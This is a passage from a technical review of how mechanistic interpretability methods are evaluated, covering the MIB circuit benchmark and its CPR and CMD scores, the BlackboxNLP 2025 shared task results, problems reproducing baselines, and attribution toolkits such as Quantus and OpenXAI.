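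The researchers also checked how realistic their models were. The weights were distributed much like those of ordinarily trained networks, and ACDC's behavior on these models was closer to its behavior on ordinary networks than its behavior on compiled networks was. But this realism makes the known circuit less certain. Swapping or mean-ablating single components outside the circuit had almost no effect, but setting them to zero sometimes changed the answer. Ablating everything outside the circuit at once sharply reduced accuracy in some models. In the model that calculates the share of "x", only 28.9% of outputs stayed within 0.1 of the original. An evaluator should therefore use the replacement method that matches how the model was trained.

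Attribution tests have the same trade-off. Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of Llama-3.2-1B to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. They scored methods by how much of the attribution fell on that word, with 1 as the ideal. When the model responded very reliably, removing one word at a time scored 1.00, Shapley sampling 0.67 and integrated gradients 0.04. In a version that responded less reliably but did better at other tasks, the same methods scored 0.08, 0.06 and −0.01. The ranking was the same, but the low scores could mean that the methods failed or that the model's response also depended on other words.

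A useful compromise is to test methods on several models, from compiled to fully trained, and see where the methods begin to fail. Bayat Makou and colleagues' two-rule transformers fall between these extremes because the researchers chose the rules, but the network learned how to carry them out during training.

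## What the shared benchmarks measure and leave out

Researchers who test their own method can choose the prompts, the replacement values and the circuit size that suit it. A shared benchmark fixes most of these choices. The main benchmark for circuits is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025 with a public leaderboard.

### What MIB fixes in advance

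MIB tests circuit discovery on GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are IOI, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, science questions from ARC, and simple multiple-choice questions that contain their own answer ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"). Mueller and colleagues concentrate on combinations of model and task where the model gets at least 75% of the examples right. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, give the size of each dataset:

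| Task | Training | Validation | Each test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 |
| Subtraction | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 |
| ARC (Easy) | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 |
| ARC (Challenge) | 1,119 | 299 | 586 |
| Multiple choice | 110 | 50 | 50 |

Researchers find circuits on the training data and adjust their settings on the validation data. They can try a method on the public test set as often as they like, but they have to upload their circuits to the leaderboard to get a score on the private test set. For IOI, the private set contains names and objects that don't appear in the public training or test data.

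The benchmarks guard against hand-picked successes mainly by testing every method on the same test set, which its inventor didn't choose. The private set also makes it hard to tune a method to the test, and the new names and objects show whether a circuit depends on particular words. This check is useful for IOI, where the hand-built circuit did much worse with some objects than with others. It is less demanding than testing whether a circuit transfers to another sentence structure.

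MIB also gives each prompt one fixed counterfactual, so researchers can't search for one that improves their results. Arad and colleagues say this keeps the evaluation consistent. The drawback is that a circuit only has to work with that one counterfactual.

### Two scores for a range of circuit sizes

A discovery method usually ranks edges and leaves the size of the circuit open. MIB therefore scores circuits with at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the model's edges, and plots the normalised faithfulness f against size. A circuit made of whole components counts as containing all their outgoing edges, which puts both kinds of circuit on the same scale. Two areas summarize the curve:

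CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) = area under f

CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) = area between f and 1

A higher CPR is better, and the best possible CMD is 0. Suppose f is 0, 0.8, 1.2 and 1 at sizes 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 (as fractions of all edges). The trapezoidal rule averages the values at the two ends of each range and multiplies by its width:

| Range of sizes | Average f | Adds to CPR | Average distance from 1 | Adds to CMD |
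|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Total | | 0.99 | | 0.19 |

The CPR is almost 1 because the larger circuits overshoot by about as much as the smaller ones fall short. CMD counts both as errors. (The rule overstates CMD a little here. A straight line from 0.8 to 1.2 crosses 1 on the way, and the exact area would be 0.15.)

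Arad and colleagues suggest using CPR to find circuits that make the model do well at the task, and CMD to find circuits that explain everything the model does, including unwanted behavior. These goals conflict because, for any given set of circuits, CMD is at least as large as the difference between CPR and 1. A CPR of 2, for example, implies a CMD of at least 1. According to *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, MIB builds circuits for CPR by ranking edges by their signed scores, which leaves out edges that hurt performance. For CMD, it ranks edges by the absolute value of their scores. A method's CPR and CMD are therefore usually measured on different families of circuits.

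Both areas give every percentage point of size the same weight. Half of the score comes from sizes above 50%, where a circuit hardly narrows down which edges matter. A method whose circuits do nothing with 1% of the edges or fewer but match the model perfectly from 2% upwards would have a CMD of only about 0.015, an excellent score. In GPT-2 small, 1% is about 325 edges, so this method would have failed at every size a person could hope to study edge by edge.

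### The 2025 competition

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used MIB for a competition in 2025. Three teams entered eight circuit methods. These are some of the CMD scores that Arad and colleagues published:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen | Multiple choice, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
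| Improved edge selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – |
| Path scoring | 0.02 | 0.57 | – | – |

A curve that stays at zero until half of the edges are included and then rises in a straight line to 1 has a CMD of 0.75. Random circuits score about the same, as we would expect if they did nothing even with half of the model's edges.

A method's rank in one setting was a poor predictor of its rank in another. Improved edge selection had the lowest CMD on IOI in Qwen and tied for the lowest in GPT-2, but its CMD was far worse than EAP-IG's on Llama's multiple-choice questions. Path scoring, which rates whole routes from input to output instead of single edges, nearly matched GPT-2 on IOI but failed on the same task in Qwen. Rankings also depended on the score used. On the same Llama questions, improved edge selection had a higher CPR than EAP-IG, at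 1.22 against 1.05. Arad and colleagues conclude that there was no clear winner. They also note that not every team entered every setting, possibly because of limits on memory, time or hardware.

### Choosing edges and combining methods

The improved edge selection came from a team at the Technion in Israel. They kept EAP-IG's scoring and changed how the scores become a circuit, after noticing that some scores changed sign between samples. Across ten samples, this happened to 9.1% of edges for IOI in GPT-2 and 6.5% for multiple choice in Qwen, not counting edges whose average score was practically zero. They made three changes:

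1. A bootstrap filter drops edges whose sign is uncertain.
2. A quota fills a fixed share of the circuit with the highest positive scores before absolute size decides the rest.
3. An optimization program looks for the connected set of edges with the highest total score, where the usual method adds edges one step at a time.

Arad and colleagues list the entry under all three changes, but the team reports in its paper that it used only the quota and the optimization program for its CMD circuits. It used the filter for CPR, which improved in all six validation settings. Used alone, the filter raised CMD from 0.04 to 0.10 on IOI in GPT-2 and from 0.03 to 0.28 in Qwen, but lowered it from 0.06 to 0.04 in Gemma. The score of 0.02 on GPT-2 is therefore not evidence that removing unstable edges makes a circuit behave more like the model.

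The filter is also more lenient than it looks. It keeps an edge if the interval

mean ± 1.96 · s / √τ

lies clearly on one side of zero, where τ is the number of resamples and s is the standard deviation of the edge's score across them. But s already estimates the uncertainty of the average score, so dividing it by √τ makes the interval too narrow. Suppose the mean is 0.10, s is 0.10 and τ is 10. The formula gives an interval from 0.04 to 0.16, which suggests that the edge is reliably positive. The usual bootstrap interval would run from −0.10 to 0.30. Raising τ would narrow the filter's interval further without any new data.

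The optimization program found sets of edges with much higher total scores than the usual method did, but the circuits were barely more faithful. The Technion team therefore suspect that the edge scores are the weak point. Results for exact patching support this. On IOI in Qwen, circuits built from exact single-edge effects had a CPR of 1.21, below EAP-IG's 1.63. Even perfect measurements of individual edges may not identify the best circuit, because edges interact.

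A team led from LMU Munich, whose paper is also called *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods in three ways. The first ensemble averages the edge scores from three versions of edge attribution patching. The second uses EAP-IG's scores as the starting point for Edge Pruning, which is slower but more precise. The third, a hybrid, averages all four sets of scores. On the private test set, the hybrid's CPR averaged 1.83 over three settings, compared with 1.59 for EAP-IG, and both had an average CMD that rounds to 0.03. The first ensemble did no better than EAP-IG overall, because its gains on IOI were offset by a fall from 1.15 to 0.79 on multiple choice.

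### Baselines that change from run to run

Some of the improvements over EAP-IG disappear when its private-test scores are used as the baseline. Arad and colleagues describe all the scores in their table as private-test results, but the EAP-IG scores in the first three columns (0.03, 0.02 and 0.08) are identical to the public-test scores that the Munich team copied from Mueller and colleagues. The Munich team give EAP-IG's private-test scores as 0.02, 0.01 and 0.05. Compared with these, the improved edge selection ties with EAP-IG on IOI in both models and does worse on multiple-choice questions with Qwen.

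Reruns of EAP-IG differ by more than the methods do. These are CPR scores on the public test set:

| Setting | EAP-IG, as first published | EAP-IG, Technion's rerun | Hybrid ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 1.85 | 2.49 | 2.23 |
| IOI, Qwen | 1.63 | 2.27 | 1.83 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 1.16 | 1.06 | 1.22 |

On both IOI settings, the rerun of the old method beats the ensemble meant to improve on it. The Munich team also say they could not precisely reproduce the baselines, and neither paper explains the gap. Different settings or software versions could be responsible. Until the cause is known, researchers should compare a new method with a baseline they ran themselves using the same code.

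Each multiple-choice test set also contains only 50 questions, so a difference of a few hundredths in CMD could easily come from the choice of questions.

### The leaderboard in late 2026

In September 2026, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reported first place on the official leaderboard for a method that learns its importance scores by training. Its average score of 5.6 must be a CPR, because a CMD that high would be far worse than random. This means that, averaged over the circuit sizes, its circuits recover more than five times the full model's gain over the empty model. Their average CMD would be at least 4.6. The method may be very good at finding parts of the model that favor the right answer, but its circuits don't reproduce how strongly the full model prefers that answer.

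Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues make the same criticism in *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026) and show the overshoot for GPT-2 small on IOI. They also object that the linear scale gives sizes from 1% to 2% only as much weight as sizes from 50% to 51%. They instead measure the area on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase in size between 0.1% and 100% of the components gets a third of the weight. On the linear scale, the range from 0.1% to 1% gets less than a hundredth.

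They add two measures of what happens when the circuit is removed:

kill = (m(model) − m(model without circuit)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

net = kill on the target task, capped at 1, minus the average kill on the other tasks, counting negative values as zero

Suppose the model scores 4, the empty model −1 and the model without the circuit 0. Kill is then 4/5 = 0.8. If patching the same components gives kill scores of 0.3 and −0.1 on two other tasks, net is 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65. A circuit full of general-purpose components would have a high kill and a low net. MIB can't detect such a circuit because it never tests circuits on other tasks.

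Vaidyanathan and colleagues also propose a discovery method, JuntaLearner, which patches many components together and learns which sets matter. On MIB's public test data, it beat Matryoshka attribution's released circuits on kill, net and CMD. The CMD result is more convincing because the researchers designed kill and net alongside their method.

### Finding where a model stores a variable

MIB has a second track for methods that look for a particular variable inside a model, such as the carried 1 in an addition. Entrants submit a function that converts a hidden vector into features and back, and name the features that hold the variable. The test is an interchange intervention. For example, 17 + 25 carries a 1 and 13 + 25 doesn't. If the evaluator copies the right features from the first problem into the second, the model should answer 48 instead of 38. The score is the percentage of pairs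 with the expected output, averaged over layers and over sets of counterfactuals:

| Features | Continent of a city, Gemma | Answer to a multiple-choice question, Gemma | Carried 1, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned from labeled examples | 75 | 95 | 54 |
| Selected dimensions of the hidden vector | 66 | 84 | 47 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 64 | 73 | 38 |
| The whole vector | 48 | 61 | 35 |

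Mueller and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders gave no better features than the ordinary dimensions of the hidden vector. In the results that Arad and colleagues reproduce, the autoencoder features average lower in all 12 comparisons, though some of the gaps are only a point or two, and in a few cases the autoencoder scores slightly higher at its best layer. These results concern variables that researchers chose in advance. An autoencoder might still help find variables that nobody thought to look for.

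The averages include layers where the model may not have computed the variable yet, so a low average doesn't mean the method failed everywhere. The score at the best layer can be just as misleading, because copying the whole vector there gives the expected multiple-choice answer 100% of the time in both Gemma and Llama, even though it doesn't separate the variable from anything else in the vector. The cities task is harder to pass this way because it requires isolating one attribute of a city from the others.

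The only team to enter this track in 2025 added non-linear steps to the first method in the table. On Llama, this raised the score for a city's country from 58 to 70. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible function can find variables the model doesn't contain. A simpler, less flexible version did about as well, which makes it less likely that flexibility explains the gain but doesn't rule it out. For the carried 1, the simpler version scored 53, no better than the existing method.

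### Toolkits for feature attribution

Feature attribution has no equivalent of MIB's private test set, but it has toolkits that standardize the metrics. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2023) released *Quantus*, a library with more than 30 metrics. These cover faithfulness, stability, complexity of the explanation, sensitivity to randomized weights, formal requirements such as completeness, and whether the highest attribution scores fall on the right object. Most of the metrics return one score per input, and the user decides whether to average them. An evaluator can therefore calculate the spread or Krippendorff's alpha from the scores Quantus already returns.

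*OpenXAI*, which Agarwal, Krishna and colleagues released in 2022, supplies trained models, datasets (mostly tables such as credit records) and leaderboards that rank methods by their average score over test inputs. One of its faithfulness metrics makes small random changes to the features that an explanation scores highest, then averages the size of the resulting changes in the model's output. A larger average counts as better. OpenXAI also compares average scores between groups of people, which can reveal that a method explains decisions about one group less well than decisions about another.

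For linear models, OpenXAI treats the coefficients as the correct explanation, which builds in one definition of importance. In the earlier model 3a + b, with a = 1 and b = 5, ranking the inputs by coefficient puts a first. Gradient times input puts b first, because b contributes 5 to the output and a contributes 3. OpenXAI would mark that second ranking as wrong, although it correctly orders the inputs by their contribution to the output.

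Some of its stability metrics divide the change in the explanation by the change in the model's output. This avoids penalizing an explanation that changes because the output did. But the ratio would be very large in the earlier example of max(a, b), where the correct gradient switches features while the output stays the same.

Some more recent tools add known answers to check explanations against, as in Lee and colleagues' hand-built networks, and others cover more methods. *CircuitKIT* combines thirteen circuit-discovery algorithms and six diagnostics in one library, with matched baselines. Such tools make it easier to run several tests on the same explanation, but evaluators still have to choose the tests and decide how to report them.

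### What a high rank leaves open

MIB calculates faithfulness from average logit differences, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. The 75% accuracy rule makes sense, because there is little to recover when the model can't do the task. But it means the model gets most of the test prompts right, and circuits for ARC and IOI are much worse at reproducing its errors than its correct answers.

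The organizers could fix part of this without any new circuits. They already run every submission on every test prompt, so they could publish how often the circuit's answer matches the model's, separately for prompts the model gets right and wrong, along with the worst few percent of differences. The 1,000 IOI prompts are enough to bound the 95th percentile to within a little over one percentage point. The 50 multiple-choice questions are too few, because any such bound at 95% confidence requires at least 59 questions.

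The single counterfactual scheme affects the rankings as well as the circuits. Edge attribution patching without integrated gradients had a CMD of 0.03 for IOI in GPT-2 when it scored edges with the benchmark's own counterfactuals, and 0.29 when it scored them with mean values. But on MIB's InterpBench model, whose circuit is known, the version with mean values did better, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.78 against 0.73. Some of the difference in CMD may therefore come from using the same replacement for discovery and testing. Adding a second replacement for each task would show how much of the difference comes from this.

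None of the scores measure whether a method finds the same circuit from different training samples. The leaderboard accepts one set of edge scores or circuits for each model and task, so it can't distinguish a reliable method from one that got a good training sample by luck. If it required circuits from three or more training samples, the organizers could report how much the circuits overlap and how much their faithfulness varies. This would also multiply the computation, which the leaderboard doesn't record and which may already have kept teams away from the larger models. The largest, Llama-3.1 8B, is small compared with the leading models of 2026.

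A circuit's score also doesn't measure whether anyone understands what its components do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks only test whether the circuit is located, and proposes a benchmark for explaining the components. It builds on InterpBench, where the correct explanation comes from the program behind each circuit.

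In 2026, BlackboxNLP invited researchers to recheck published interpretability results, with submissions due by the end of July. Participants could tune the baselines more carefully, add random baselines, remove parts of a method to see which matter, or try other models, tasks and metrics. The organizers welcomed negative results. MIB's EAP-IG baseline would be a good candidate for rechecking, since two teams tried to reproduce it and got different numbers.
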